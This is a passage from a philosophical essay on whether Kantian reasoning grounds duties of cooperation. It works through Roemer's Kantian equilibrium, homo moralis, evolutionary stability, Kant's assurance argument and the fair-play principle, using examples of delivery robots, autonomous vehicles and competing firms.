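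Roemer also proves that a simple Kantian equilibrium is efficient in the large class of games where more effort by others always helps a player or always hurts her. Efficient means that no other set of choices would leave somebody better off and nobody worse off. Suppose that on a shared lake every extra hour the others fish lowers your catch, and that everyone's favourite common limit is four hours a day. If you fished for three hours and everyone else for five, you would be worse off than under the common limit. You would do better if the others cut back to three hours as well, and even then you would prefer that everyone fished for four. The same argument shows that any unequal timetable leaves whoever fishes least worse off.

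### When the best common plan includes defecting

Suppose parking spaces become scarcer, and a vehicle that withholds its reports while the other sends them now gets 7 rather than 5. The rest of the table stays the same, and this is still a prisoner's dilemma. If both vehicles cooperate with probability p, each now averages 3p² + 7p(1 − p) + (1 − p)², or 1 + 5p − 3p². This average is highest, at about 3.08, when p is 5/6. So a vehicle that does what it would like both to do will withhold its reports one time in six.

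The reason is that two cooperators share 6 points between them, while a defector and a cooperator share 7. If both sides defect occasionally, they produce the 7 fairly often and the bad outcome, in which both defect, only once in 36 encounters. Plain cooperation is the best common strategy as long as the lone defector gets no more than 6. Roemer (2017) gives the general formula in *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism*. He had already concluded in *Kantian Allocations* (2006) that Kant's imperative requires cooperation only if its rewards are great enough, which he called "a sobering thought for philosophical Kantians". This conclusion should trouble them only if the rule Roemer uses is Kant's imperative.

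Two vehicles that each tried to maximise the sum of both payoffs would also settle on 5/6. Roemer states that in any symmetric game, the simple Kantian equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium among players who each maximise the total. So we can't always tell from someone's conduct whether she is asking the K-question or counting the other player's welfare as equal to her own. Roemer doubts, though, that people who cooperate are trying to maximise the total.

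### Being partly Kantian

Few people ask only what would happen if everyone acted as they do, and few never ask it. The economists Alger and Weibull, in *Homo moralis*, describe an agent in between, with utility

(1 − k) × V(x, y) + k × V(x, x).

The first part is what the agent actually gets, and the second is what it would get if the other player acted as it does. The number k is the agent's degree of morality. An agent with k = 0 is the selfish agent of economics textbooks, and one with k = 1 is what Alger and Weibull call *homo kantiensis*. They show that evolution can favour partly Kantian agents, with k between 0 and 1, when agents can't see each other's preferences and tend to meet others like themselves. The stable value of k equals the strength of that tendency.

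Here is what such an agent makes of the standard game, if it has to choose one act or the other without flipping coins.

| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of cooperating | 3 | 3k |
| Utility of defecting | 5 − 4k | 1 |
| Cooperating is at least as good when | k ≥ 1/2 | k ≥ 1/3 |

An agent whose k is 0.4 therefore cooperates with a defector and defects against a cooperator, which is roughly the opposite of what most people think decent. The agent gives up 2 points by cooperating with a cooperator (3 instead of 5) but only 1 by cooperating with a defector (0 instead of 1), and the imagined benefit of everyone's acting alike is the same in both cases. The formula leaves out gratitude and the idea that a partner who cooperates has a better claim to cooperation in return.

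In the stag hunt the formula gives a more attractive result. Against a partner who hunts hare, hunting stag is worth 4k and hunting hare is worth 3, so an agent with k above 3/4 hunts stag whatever its partner does, and two such agents never both end up hunting hare. Altruism doesn't help, because a partner who hunts hare gets 3 whichever animal the altruist hunts. This fits a general finding in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) that morality, unlike altruism, can eliminate inefficient equilibria in coordination games.

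### Two robots at a narrow passage

The examples so far have favoured players who do the same thing. But suppose two delivery robots meet at a passage wide enough for one. The robot that goes first gets 3, and the one that waits gets 2. If both go, they jam, and if both wait, neither gets through. In either case, each gets 0.

| Narrow passage | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
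| A waits | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

A robot that asks which action it would like both to take finds that "go" and "wait" each yield 0. Randomising does better. If each robot goes with probability p, each averages 5p(1 − p), which peaks at 1.25 when p = 1/2. That is only slightly more than the 1.2 each that two selfish robots get by randomising in Nash equilibrium. Roemer's proof of efficiency doesn't apply, because each robot does better when the other does the opposite of what it does.

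A right-of-way rule does much better. If the first robot to arrive goes and the other waits, the first gets 3 and the second gets 2, so a robot that arrives first half the time averages 2.5. Even a robot that always had to wait would get more than it does from the coin. Both robots follow the same rule, although one goes and the other waits.

Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2017), in *Experiment-inspired comments on John Roemer’s theory of cooperation*, use a similar game to object that Roemer's theory fails wherever cooperation requires a division of labour. A good meal may need one person to hunt and another to gather, and it would be foolish for both to do whichever they would rather have everyone do. They point out that in Kant's formula the crucial noun is "maxim" rather than "action", and that a Kantian in such a game could adopt the maxim of doing the opposite of what the other player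 does. (Two robots that tried this at the same moment would still need something to settle who moves first.)

Kant's test therefore applies to maxims, which are more flexible than actions because they mention circumstances and can prescribe different acts in different ones. Braham and van Hees made this point in a 2020 symposium on Roemer's book *How We Cooperate*, and Roemer (2020), in *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier*, presumes that they are correct. He also admits that he was ambiguous about whether his way of choosing is rational or moral. Others in the symposium discussed this issue, with Itai Sher writing on the normative aspects of Kantian equilibrium and Peter Vallentyne on the rationality of cooperation (Erasmus University Rotterdam, 2020). The issue also matters for Loke, because if the K-question is only a sensible way for players with common interests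 to get what they want, a machine that ignores it is using a poor strategy, and we have no reason yet to call it unethical.

### Asking about rules

An obvious fix is to ask which *rule* one would want everybody to follow. Loke's examples already tend towards this, since "leave when the battery is four-fifths full" requires different actions from different machines at any given moment.

Something like this is quite easy to build into machines. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) gives a short program for games like the narrow passage. The two robots are numbered 1 and 2. Each picks 0 or 1 at random and sends it to the other. If the digits differ, robot 1 goes, and if they match, robot 2 goes. Each robot goes half the time, and they never jam. Since their programs are identical, it seems natural to say that they act on one law.

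But the same method works in the prisoner's dilemma where a lone defector gets 7. If a shared draw decides which vehicle withholds its reports, each averages 3.5, which is more than either steady cooperation or defecting one time in six yields. Istrate is reluctant to call such an arrangement Kantian, because in each encounter one player sacrifices itself so that the other can take advantage of it. Whether that is objectionable seems to depend on whether the players agreed to take turns and will meet often enough for the turns to even out, neither of which the K-question covers.

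Moving to rules does not always produce a single answer either. On a walkway, everyone keeping left works as well as everyone keeping right, so two machines could each reason perfectly and still collide. Istrate shows that the loss from this kind of mismatch can be arbitrarily large. A city can fix it by announcing a convention, but then the convention, rather than the machines' reasoning, determines which side they keep to.

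The names of the actions matter as well. In the narrow passage, the K-question has no good answer if the options are "go" and "wait", but an obvious one if they are "take your own turn" and "take the other robot's turn", even though the robots can make the same movements under either description. *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games* (Salonia, 2024) shows that the predictions of both Roemer's theory and *homo moralis* depend on labels in this way. So the K-question doesn't avoid the problem of how to word a maxim. Somebody still has to decide what counts as doing the same thing, and a programmer does this when drawing up the list of options.

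A worse difficulty arises once rules may assign roles, because a player can then favour herself. She can't easily do this in the simple version of the K-question, where everybody must do the same thing. The owner of a robot from firm A might sincerely want everyone to follow the rule "robots from firm A go first", which would bring that robot 3 at every passage. Every robot in the city could follow this rule without jamming.

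One way to exclude it is to make the players choose before they know their roles. *Universalization and altruism* (Laslier, 2021) takes up Braham and van Hees's view of a maxim as leading to different choices in different circumstances. Each player chooses a complete plan, such as "go if I arrive first, wait if I arrive second", and chance then assigns the roles. A robot that could belong to either firm has no reason to favour firm A.

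Laslier proves that a *homo moralis* with degree of morality k who chooses this way acts in each role like an altruist who gives the other player's payoff a weight of k. At k = 1 each player's choice maximises the sum of the payoffs, given what the other does. This makes the repaired K-question fairer, but also more like utilitarianism. The impartiality comes from the uncertainty about roles, which neither Loke nor Roemer's simple theory includes.

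### Whose preferences count?

White complained that Sen confused liking with willing, and Roemer's theory is explicitly about liking. It ranks the possible worlds by how much the player gets in each, whereas Kant's imperative is supposed to bind a rational being regardless of what it wants.

The owner of a heavy armoured robot that comes off best in every collision may well prefer a city where all robots push through to one where all robots give way, and would then answer the K-question with "push". Roemer could reply that his central claims concern players in similar positions, and the armoured robot is not in one. Korsgaard's version of the universal-law test also has trouble with this owner, because the maxim "To arrive sooner, I will push through" might still achieve its purpose for a robot that wins, even if everyone adopted it. But a Kantian can then ask whether the owner is treating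 the people whose parcels end up in the gutter merely as means, and the K-question has no such second stage.

The K-question is also stricter than Kant in one respect. His test rules out some maxims and usually permits many. In the stag hunt, a hunter whose maxim is "To be sure of eating tonight, I will hunt hare" passes the test, since everyone could do the same and eat. Under the K-question he must hunt the stag, because each hunter gets 4 if all hunt stag and only 3 if all hunt hare. The K-question always requires the best common action, so it leaves none of the latitude that Kant allows in deciding when to help others.

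"All of us" means all the players in the table, which leaves out customers and pedestrians. Two firms that ask the K-question may therefore still fix prices or crowd pedestrians off the pavement. One could add these people to the table, but the question doesn't require it.

Several economists and computer scientists who work with these models claim only a loose link to Kant. Istrate calls the connection "quite loose" and adds that Kantian equilibrium could instead be seen as a form of rule utilitarianism, on which right acts follow the rules that would produce the most welfare. Grillo (2026), in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, places the approach closer to rule-consequentialism than to the categorical imperative, because the player judges an action by the consequences of everyone's doing it. This seems right, except that a rule utilitarian counts everybody's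 welfare and Roemer's player counts only her own. In a symmetric game, where everyone gains equally from a common strategy, both would choose the same one.

Istrate reports a different criticism from the social theorist Jon Elster, who holds that Kantian optimisation involves magical thinking, in which people act as if their own choice could make others choose the same. For example, a voter may feel that if she stays at home, the rest of her party's supporters will too. She treats her choice as a cause of theirs, when it is at most evidence of what they will do.

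Some people probably do think like this, but the K-question doesn't require it. Salonia distinguishes someone who believes that her action influences other people from someone who values an action for what would happen if everyone took it. The second person can know that the others will do as they please. Likewise, Kant's borrower imagines a world of false promises without supposing that his own lie will create it. If two robots run the same program on the same information, their choices really do match, with no magic involved, but then even a selfish designer has reason to make them cooperate.

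### Unequal players

Delivery firms have different budgets, so it is not obvious what acting alike means for them. We can adapt an example from Grillo to two firms deciding how much to spend on shared sensors along a street. The small firm has 1 unit of money and the large one has 3. Each firm's payoff is both firms' total spending on sensors multiplied by the money that firm has left.

If each firm does the best it can given what the other does, the large one spends 1.5 and the small one spends nothing. Their payoffs are 2.25 and 1.5. Both could do better if they spent more in total, but they can't work out how from the K-question in its plain form, because the small firm would like each to spend 0.5 and the large one would like each to spend more.

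Roemer extends his theory to such cases by having the players imagine everyone scaling their contributions up or down by the same proportion. Here each firm spends half its budget. The sensors get 2 units, which is efficient, but the large firm's payoff is 3 and the small firm's is 1. The small firm got 1.5 when nobody was being Kantian, so it could reasonably object to calling this cooperation.

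Grillo proposes that players act alike when their actions bring them equal gains over the uncooperative outcome. The small firm then spends 0.1875 and the large one 1.8125, and each ends up 0.125 better off than at the start. Grillo proves that this method never leaves anyone worse off than at the Nash equilibrium.

| | Small firm spends | Large firm spends | Small firm's payoff | Large firm's payoff |
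|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each for itself | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Same share of budget | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Equal gains | 0.1875 | 1.8125 | 1.625 | 2.375 |

The equal-gains method has its own problems. We have to compare one firm's gains with the other's, which is easier with money than with minutes lost by a courier and by an ambulance. The method also measures gains from a point where the small firm was paying nothing, and Grillo accepts that one may doubt whether this uncooperative outcome is a fair benchmark. The large firm might think that half of each budget was the fair division all along, and that the small firm is merely complaining that it can no longer free-ride. I don't see how asking what everyone should do could settle this dispute, since the firms disagree about what would count as everyone doing the same.

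### Do people reason this way?

Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre compared two choices with identical payoffs. In the first, 46 people each played a single prisoner's dilemma with an anonymous partner, choosing between a circle and a square. If both players chose the circle, they got €10 each, and if both chose the square, they got €6 each. If they chose differently, the player who chose the square got €15 and the other got €1. In the second, 20 people faced the same four amounts, but their payoff depended on whether the temperature in Istanbul was above or below 16 degrees instead of on a partner's choice. The square paid €5 more than the circle in either case.

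All 20 people who bet on the weather chose the square, and 17 of them explained that it paid more either way. Of the 46 people with a human partner, 13 (28 per cent) chose the circle. Confusion probably doesn't explain their choice, because the game with a partner is no harder to understand than the bet on Istanbul's weather. Some people evidently treat another person's choice differently from the weather, as Roemer's theory predicts.

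It is less clear that the cooperators were asking the K-question. When the experimenters gave cooperators in their games a list of reasons, the most popular was that joint earnings would be higher. The reason closest to Roemer's, that this was the choice they would like everybody to make, came second. Few chose a wish to help others at their own expense or a belief that it is wrong to take advantage of people. With these payoffs, all of the reasons support choosing the circle, and Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre don't claim that their experiments can distinguish Kantian reasoning from a concern for efficiency or fairness.

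In another version, the experimenters assured the players that their partner had chosen the circle, and the share of cooperators rose to 49 per cent. Someone who asks only what she would like both players to do should not need this assurance, since her answer doesn't depend on what her partner does. *Homo moralis* doesn't explain the rise either. Cooperating in this game costs €5 whatever the partner does, so an agent would choose the circle if k is at least 5/9 and the square otherwise. The people who cooperated only once they were sure of their partner seem to have had a motive that neither model includes, perhaps to avoid being the only one who cooperated, or to return a favour.

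## Does the duty hold when others do not cooperate?

The people who chose the circle only after learning that their partner had chosen it were guarding against a real risk. In the parking game, a vehicle that reports free spaces to everyone gets 0 each time it meets one that reports nothing, and the more dependable it is, the more easily a rival can exploit it. Can cooperators survive among such rivals, and does anyone have a duty to keep cooperating with them?

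### Who does better?

Suppose a large number of vehicles meet in random pairs and play the standard prisoner's dilemma. A share s of them always cooperate and the rest always defect. A cooperator gets 3 points from meeting another cooperator and 0 from meeting a defector, so it averages 3s. A defector gets 5 from meeting a cooperator and 1 from meeting another defector, so it averages 1 + 4s, which is higher for any s. If nine vehicles in ten cooperate, for example, cooperators average 2.7 and defectors 4.6. Owners who copy the higher-scoring strategy will therefore switch to defecting, until every vehicle defects and gets 1.

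The result changes if vehicles can recognise each other's type and cooperators defect against defectors. A cooperator then gets 3 from its own kind and 1 from defectors, an average of 1 + 2s, while a defector always gets 1, so cooperators do better even when they are a small minority.

In the stag hunt, hunters who always go for the stag do better than hare hunters only if they make up more than three-quarters of the population. The one hesitant hunter discussed earlier faced the same threshold.

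Curry and Roemer (2012), in *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization*, reach a similar result for players who reason differently, some looking for a Kantian equilibrium and others for a Nash equilibrium. If players can identify each other, the Kantians drive the Nash players to extinction in the prisoner's dilemma, because they cooperate among themselves and play the Nash strategy against everyone else. The Nash players win if players can't identify each other.

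These Kantians lose even though they know what share of the population is Kantian and cooperate only as far as that share makes it worthwhile. With the parking payoffs, they always cooperate if at least half the population is Kantian, never if a quarter or less is, and some of the time in between. But whenever they cooperate, a selfish player benefits without cooperating in return. Curry and Roemer conclude that either the Kantians die out or they behave exactly like the Nash players.

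### Signals

Much therefore depends on how cooperators recognise each other. The economist Arthur Robson suggested a "secret handshake", a signal that cooperators send before they play. Curry and Roemer point out that this works only for a while in a prisoner's dilemma, because a selfish player will eventually learn the handshake, give it and then defect.

Suppose cooperators always recognise each other, but a defector passes for a cooperator with probability e. With the parking payoffs, cooperators still do better than defectors as long as e is below 2s/(1 + 3s), where s is the share of vehicles that cooperate. If half the vehicles cooperate, the limit is 40 per cent. If only a tenth do, it is about 15 per cent, so cooperation needs the most reliable signals when it is just starting.

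Loke's proposal that cities certify cooperative robots would provide a signal of this kind, which would be more useful the harder the certificate was to forge. Curry and Roemer mention that signals can also make it easier to justify punishing defectors. A player who defects can usually say that she thought her partner was a defector. If both players had signalled that they were Kantians, she loses this excuse, and other people can punish her with a clear conscience.

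### Selfish players who learn

Roemer claimed that Kantians drive selfish players to extinction in games of pure coordination, where players only need to settle on the same good outcome. Laslier (2020) shows in *Do Kantians Drive Others to Extinction?* that this isn't always so. Lacombe (2023) explains in *Kantian evolutionary game theory* that Roemer's selfish players in the stag hunt all hunt hare, whereas a selfish hunter would do whatever gave the highest payoff. In Laslier's model, selfish hunters learn how often to hunt stag while the more successful way of reasoning, Kantian or selfish, spreads through the population.

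With the same stag hunt payoffs as before, both processes depend on whether more than three-quarters of *all* the hunters hunt stag. Suppose 40 per cent of the hunters are Kantians, who always hunt stag. If 60 per cent of the selfish hunters also hunt stag, the total is 76 per cent and stag hunting spreads. If only half of them do, the total is 70 per cent, and the Kantians die out because they keep hunting stag when too many of their partners hunt hare.

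When stag hunting spreads, the selfish hunters remain, but they learn to hunt stag and then do as well as the Kantians. Without the Kantians, only 60 per cent of the hunters would have been hunting stag, and the selfish ones would have learned to hunt hare. So a group of dependable cooperators can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish people too.

### Moving the starting point

Curry and Roemer's Kantians protect themselves by reasoning differently when they meet a selfish player. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, ask whether a Kantian could avoid exploitation without this change. They start from the version of Roemer's theory in which each player imagines everyone scaling their contributions up or down by the same proportion.

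Suppose two firms contribute to a shared network of road sensors. Each unit contributed is worth 1 to each firm, and contributing x units costs a firm x²/2. A selfish firm contributes 1 unit, because any further contribution would cost it more than it gains. Two selfish firms get 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 each. Two Kantian firms contribute 2 units each and get 4 − 2 = 2 each.

When a Kantian firm meets a selfish one, the selfish firm still contributes 1. The Kantian firm chooses a contribution x at which it wouldn't want both contributions to increase or decrease in the same proportion. A small proportional increase in both would bring it benefits in proportion to x + 1 and costs in proportion to x², so it contributes about 1.62, where x² = x + 1. After costs, the Kantian firm gets 1.31 and the selfish firm gets 2.12. The Kantian firm would have done better by being selfish, and the selfish firm does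 better than it would have against another selfish firm.

Sloev and Lianos apply the test only to what a firm contributes above the selfish level, which here is 1. The selfish firm contributes nothing above that level, and doubling or halving zero still gives zero. So when the Kantian firm imagines both firms scaling up, only its own contribution changes. It would lose by contributing more than 1, so it contributes 1 and both firms get 1.5.

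| Pair of firms | Payoffs under the usual test | Payoffs under Sloev and Lianos's test |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian and Kantian | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Kantian and selfish | 1.31, 2.12 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Selfish and selfish | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Under the new test, a Kantian firm never does worse than a selfish one, and it does better whenever it meets another Kantian. A population of Kantians is therefore evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few selfish newcomers would do worse than everyone else.

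This removes the free rider's advantage, but a Kantian firm still has to recognise what kind of partner it has, because it contributes 2 units with another Kantian firm and 1 with a non-Kantian one. Sloev and Lianos assume that it can. They also assume that two Kantian firms contribute 2 each, although the worse outcome, in which they contribute 1 each, would also pass the test. They leave open how players would come to choose the selfish level as their starting point. It seems a natural choice, but it is another decision about what counts as everyone doing the same thing, which the K-question doesn't settle.

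### Other people's failures

We can't tell whether people ought to cooperate from whether cooperators prosper. Cheats may well do better than honest people in some trades, but Kant didn't regard this as a reason to cheat. In the *Groundwork*, he considers someone who follows the moral law strictly but can't count on others to do the same. He says the law still binds that person because it commands categorically. In his view, we must act as lawmakers in a kingdom of ends even though that kingdom is merely possible, and other people's bad conduct may be what keeps it from being actual.

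When others break the moral law, it remains in force only for what it required to begin with, and the universal-law test gives no general duty to cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas. The law therefore does not fully answer an owner who says that the other firm started it. Some narrower duties survive the other side's defection. An owner still may not make lying promises, for example, or adopt a policy of never helping anyone. But the duty to help leaves room to choose whom to help, and it would be odd if owners could not favour firms that don't take advantage of theirs.

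### Kant's assurance argument

Kant makes one kind of duty conditional on what other people do. In the *Doctrine of Right*, the part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* that deals with duties others may enforce, he says that nobody is obliged to leave other people's possessions alone unless they assure him that they will do the same with his.

Ripstein (2009) explains the reasoning in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*. Two hypothetical couriers live on an island without courts or police. Each has a store of batteries, and they agree on who owns which. If one courier leaves the other's batteries alone without assurance that the other will do the same, he puts his own at the other's disposal and so allows himself to become a mere means to another person's purposes. Kant thinks people have a duty, which he calls rightful honour, not to do that. Since the other courier is in the same position,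 neither has an enforceable duty to leave the other's batteries alone.

Kant's point is that nobody may *compel* another person to serve his purposes one-sidedly, and this would remain true even if everyone were perfectly decent. This differs from the worry about being taken advantage of, which Ripstein attributes to Thomas Hobbes. For Hobbes, the problem is strategic, because without assurance nobody will perform his side of a bargain first.

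For Kant, what a person is entitled to do depends on whether there is a system that restrains everybody, not on how a particular neighbour has behaved so far. He is therefore not recommending tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the other side's last move. Ripstein says tit for tat may be prudent, but Kant thinks no one has to wait to be robbed, and tit for tat makes a courier wait until the other has shown himself hostile.

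The argument covers only acquired rights, such as those over property and under contracts. The right not to be struck or pushed doesn't depend on any assurance. The couriers may not injure each other, except in self-defence, and neither may seize what the other is physically holding, since that would interfere with his body.

The couriers aren't free to raid each other forever, either. Kant says that people who feud in this condition do each other no wrong, but do wrong in the highest degree by choosing to remain in it. If they can't avoid dealing with each other, each may force the other to join him under a common authority. Courts and police then supply the assurance, partly by discouraging theft but mainly by guaranteeing that a person whose property is taken can recover it or its value. Once they exist, the duty to respect other people's property holds in full.

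The argument therefore offers little excuse to firms in a city with working courts. If a rival's robots occupied a firm's private charging bay last week, the firm can't send its own robots to occupy the rival's bay. It should seek a remedy in court instead.

The argument also has limited bearing on cooperation. A vehicle that withholds a parking report takes nothing that belongs to anyone else, so there is no encroachment for a lack of assurance to excuse. But if two firms had contracted to exchange reports where no court would enforce the contract, then on Kant's view neither could demand as a matter of right that the other report first. If they couldn't avoid dealing with each other, both would have a duty to help set up an authority that could enforce such contracts. Loke doesn't discuss this kind of cooperation.

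### Cooperating on a condition

A Kantian may still ask whether a maxim of cooperating only with cooperators is acceptable outside the law of property. A maxim may surely mention what the other party does as one of its circumstances. Suppose an owner's maxim is "To share the benefits of reporting without being exploited, I will report to vehicles that report to me." If everyone adopts it and everyone reports, each vehicle gets 3 and nobody is exploited. The owner achieves both purposes, so there is no practical contradiction.

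But everyone could also follow this maxim without sending any reports, because each vehicle would be waiting for the other to begin. Each would then get 1. The owner can avoid this by stating who starts: "I will report at first, and go on reporting unless the other vehicle doesn't." If everyone adopts that maxim, all the vehicles report from the start.

Some forgiveness would also help. If two vehicles always copy each other's last move, one report lost to a bad connection makes them take turns withholding reports, and their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.5.

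The fisher who stays at home when enough others are cleaning the lake also has a conditional maxim, but he stops contributing because others contribute. A fisher who cleans only when enough others join in stops when his work would be wasted or when he would be doing the others' share, and it is hard to see what objection they could have.

The universal-law test therefore permits conditional cooperation, so a Kantian need not keep cooperating with defectors who exploit them. The test doesn't require conditional cooperation, since an owner who cautiously never reports to anybody also passes. Other people's failure to cooperate also can't excuse harm to third parties. If a rival's robots barge through crowds, a firm may not set its own to do the same, because the pedestrians have done nothing of the kind.

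Cooperating with everyone, whether or not they cooperate in return, might even be a fault. Ripstein notes that Kant treats a general failure to stand on one's rights as a serious vice, and that adopting other people's purposes whenever they demand it is incompatible with rightful honour. A delivery robot presumably has no honour, but its owner does and may reasonably object to a duty that would make the robot give way to anyone who bullies it.

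### When the other player is a copy

A vehicle can recognise a partner most easily when the partner is a copy of itself. Suppose two vehicles run the same program on the same information, and both have been told so. Their choices will match, so they will get either 3 each or 1 each, and neither can exploit the other.

Philosophers disagree about whether this gives a vehicle reason to cooperate. Causal decision theorists, who judge an action by what it brings about, say it doesn't, because one vehicle's choice has no effect on the other's and defecting is better whatever the other does. Their opponents reply that a vehicle reasoning this way can expect 1 when it could have expected 3.

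Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has based a reconstruction of Kant on this case, though he warns that he isn't entirely serious. He asks whether the best possible method of choosing would require any particular action from everyone, whatever their goals. Suppose it required them to defect against a copy. We could then write a second method, identical except that it required cooperation with anyone known to be using it. The second method would do better, so the first could not have been the best. The best method must therefore require cooperation with copies.

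Kokotajlo develops this into a thought experiment about what he calls a decision theory app store, where people download free apps that read their beliefs and goals and advise them what to do. One app always recommends defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. Another detects when it is advising both players and tells both to cooperate. Its users do better, so the first app must copy it or lose users. In the long run, Kokotajlo thinks, all the apps will give the same advice, as if there were only one.

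That single app would be roughly in the position of Kant's lawmaker. It couldn't recommend lying promises as a way to get money, because it would be recommending them to everyone in need and lenders would know. This closely resembles Korsgaard's practical contradiction. The app also couldn't predictably sacrifice some users to others, because the victims would delete it. Kokotajlo compares this to the formula of humanity, since the app has to serve the goals of all its users.

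A user could download the cooperative app, let it tell the other player to cooperate, and then defect. Kokotajlo answers that the app must either predict whether people will follow its advice or make their decisions for them. If it has to predict, the problem of recognising cooperators remains, and the app now has to solve it.

But suppose the app works perfectly. It gives its users a reason to cooperate that amounts to "my choice is also yours", which differs from a moral duty because it concerns getting what one wants. A vehicle programmed only to maximise its own payoff would have the same reason to cooperate with its copy, and would do so out of self-interest, as Kant's shopkeeper does when he charges a child a fair price. The reason may also vanish if the other vehicle runs a different program, although its owner is just as much a person as before.

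The reason to cooperate also varies in strength. Kokotajlo suggests that future AI systems may often deal with near-copies of themselves, such as the same model with a different prompt or some different training. Suppose a machine thinks its partner will make the same choice as it does with probability m. The expected payoff is then 3m for cooperating and 5 − 4m for defecting, so cooperating is better only if m is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. A causal decision theorist would defect even if m were 100 per cent. If the machine's owner had promised to cooperate, the duty to keep that promise wouldn't lapse when the estimate fell to 70 per cent.

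None of this benefits people who don't run the program, such as pedestrians, because Kokotajlo's lawmaker legislates only for agents inclined to take its advice.

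## Do other duty-based theories give a firmer ground?

A firm whose robots take advantage of other people's restraint can sometimes pass Kant's universal-law test by describing its purpose differently. The principle of fair play is harder to evade this way, because it starts from the benefits a person has received.

### Fair play

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the principle in 1955. He held that when people limit their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to the same restraint from others who benefit. John Rawls adopted a narrower version in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that his version binds a person only if the institution is just and she has voluntarily accepted its benefits or taken advantage of the opportunities it offers.

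Suppose robots from several delivery firms use a pavement that narrows for fifty metres. When they all push for position, they jam, and each takes ten minutes to get through. Most of the firms therefore have their robots go in single file, which takes four minutes. One firm keeps its old settings, and its robots get through in three minutes by slipping into gaps in the line. On Hart's principle, this firm owes the others the same restraint, because the line saves its robots seven minutes a trip and they don't join it.

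But if the few robots that slip into the gaps don't delay anybody, it is harder to say what the firm has done wrong. Cullity (1995), in *Moral Free Riding*, asks the same about a passenger who doesn't buy a ticket on a transport system that relies on honesty. He answers that she acts unfairly, even if the other passengers are no worse off, because she gives herself a privilege, free travel, while depending on them to go without it.

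Cullity then gives three conditions under which refusing to do one's share is unfair. The person must be better off with the scheme even after doing her share, extending the same demand to similar cases must not make practically everyone worse off, and she must not be raising a legitimate moral objection to the scheme. The firm at the station meets all three conditions. It would still save six minutes a trip if its robots queued, a general practice of queuing at bottlenecks would help nearly everyone, and the firm is in a hurry, not protesting. It would have a legitimate objection if the line blocked the entrance to a clinic and it kept its robots out for that reason.

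The principle of fair play binds only those who gain from others' cooperation. A robot that sweeps the pavement all day has no deadline, so its owner may gain nothing from a faster passage and would then owe nothing for it. The principle also creates no duty to start cooperating. If every firm's robots push, every trip takes ten minutes, but no firm is exploiting another's restraint, because none is showing any. Finally, a firm owes its restraint to the other firms in the scheme, so a pedestrian whom the robots crowd off the pavement, having contributed nothing to the line, needs some other ground for complaint.

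### Benefits nobody asked for

Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that people can't put others in their debt by giving them benefits they didn't ask for. He imagined a gang that throws books into people's houses and then demands payment, and neighbours who set up a public address system and expect everyone to take a turn as disc jockey. Similarly, a firm might have its robots wipe the camera lenses of every other robot at a charging station overnight, then bill the owners.

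Cullity agrees that the owners would owe nothing. In his example, elves repair a man's shoes overnight and charge him a fair price. Cullity argues that if we had to pay for every unrequested service worth its price, trade would become so inefficient that we would all be poorer. Unlike a demand that people queue, the elves' demand for payment therefore can't be extended to similar cases.

Nozick's critics also point out that some benefits can't be limited to people who have consented to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a village that needs a fence against tigers. For each household, the benefit outweighs its share of the work, and no fence could protect only the households that had asked for one. The clear pavement likewise can't be limited to those who asked for it, whereas the lens-wiping firm could have asked for consent first.

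The firm may still object that it is only doing what it did before the others formed a line. Cullity imagines a fisherman who says this when everyone else on his lake stops polluting it and helps to clean it up. Cullity thinks the fisherman shares the fault of the passenger without a ticket, because both depend on other people to contribute while exempting themselves. Many people who condemn the passenger would excuse the fisherman, because she took a benefit and he only received one. Cullity asks why taking should matter so much, since passengers who pay also intend to take the benefit. The passenger without a ticket may even have boarded expecting to pay a conductor, and decided not to pay only when none came.

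An opponent could answer that taking a benefit and not contributing to it are wrong only together. That would excuse the fisherman, but it wouldn't help the firm much, since the firm chooses each morning to send its robots down a route that the others keep clear.

Cullity doesn't conclude that the other firms may box the offending robots in. If everyone could use force whenever they thought others were being unfair, almost everyone would be worse off than if they left enforcement to the police. Firms that enforced the line themselves would therefore be claiming a privilege that they rely on others not to claim.

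It also seems clear that the owner, not the robot, accepts the benefit. Getting through six minutes sooner lets the firm make more deliveries but doesn't make the robot better off. An owner who knows about the line and sends its robots that way meets Rawls's requirement of voluntary acceptance. Cullity requires less. In his example, leaving your shoes outside in a certain town counts as asking for a repair, and a newcomer who does so unknowingly still has to pay, though he may not be to blame for his mistake. Likewise, a firm new to the city, with its robots on factory settings, would owe restraint even before it had heard of the line. So fair play supports calling the firm unfair, and the robot is only carrying out the firm's policy.

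### What nobody could reasonably reject

Fair play gives an awkward result when the scheme is a cartel. Suppose several sellers agree to keep their prices high and one of them quietly undercuts the rest. Cullity's condition about similar cases seems to excuse the price-cutter, since practically everyone would be worse off if sellers had to honour such agreements. But Cullity also says that gangsters can treat their associates unfairly by free riding on their own extortion rackets, and the price-cutter looks similar. Either way, this concerns only what the members owe each other, and their customers have the more serious complaint.

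Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the customers' objections count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles for regulating everyone's behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject as the terms of a free and informed agreement. To test a principle, we compare the strongest objection any individual has to it with the strongest objection any individual has to the alternatives.

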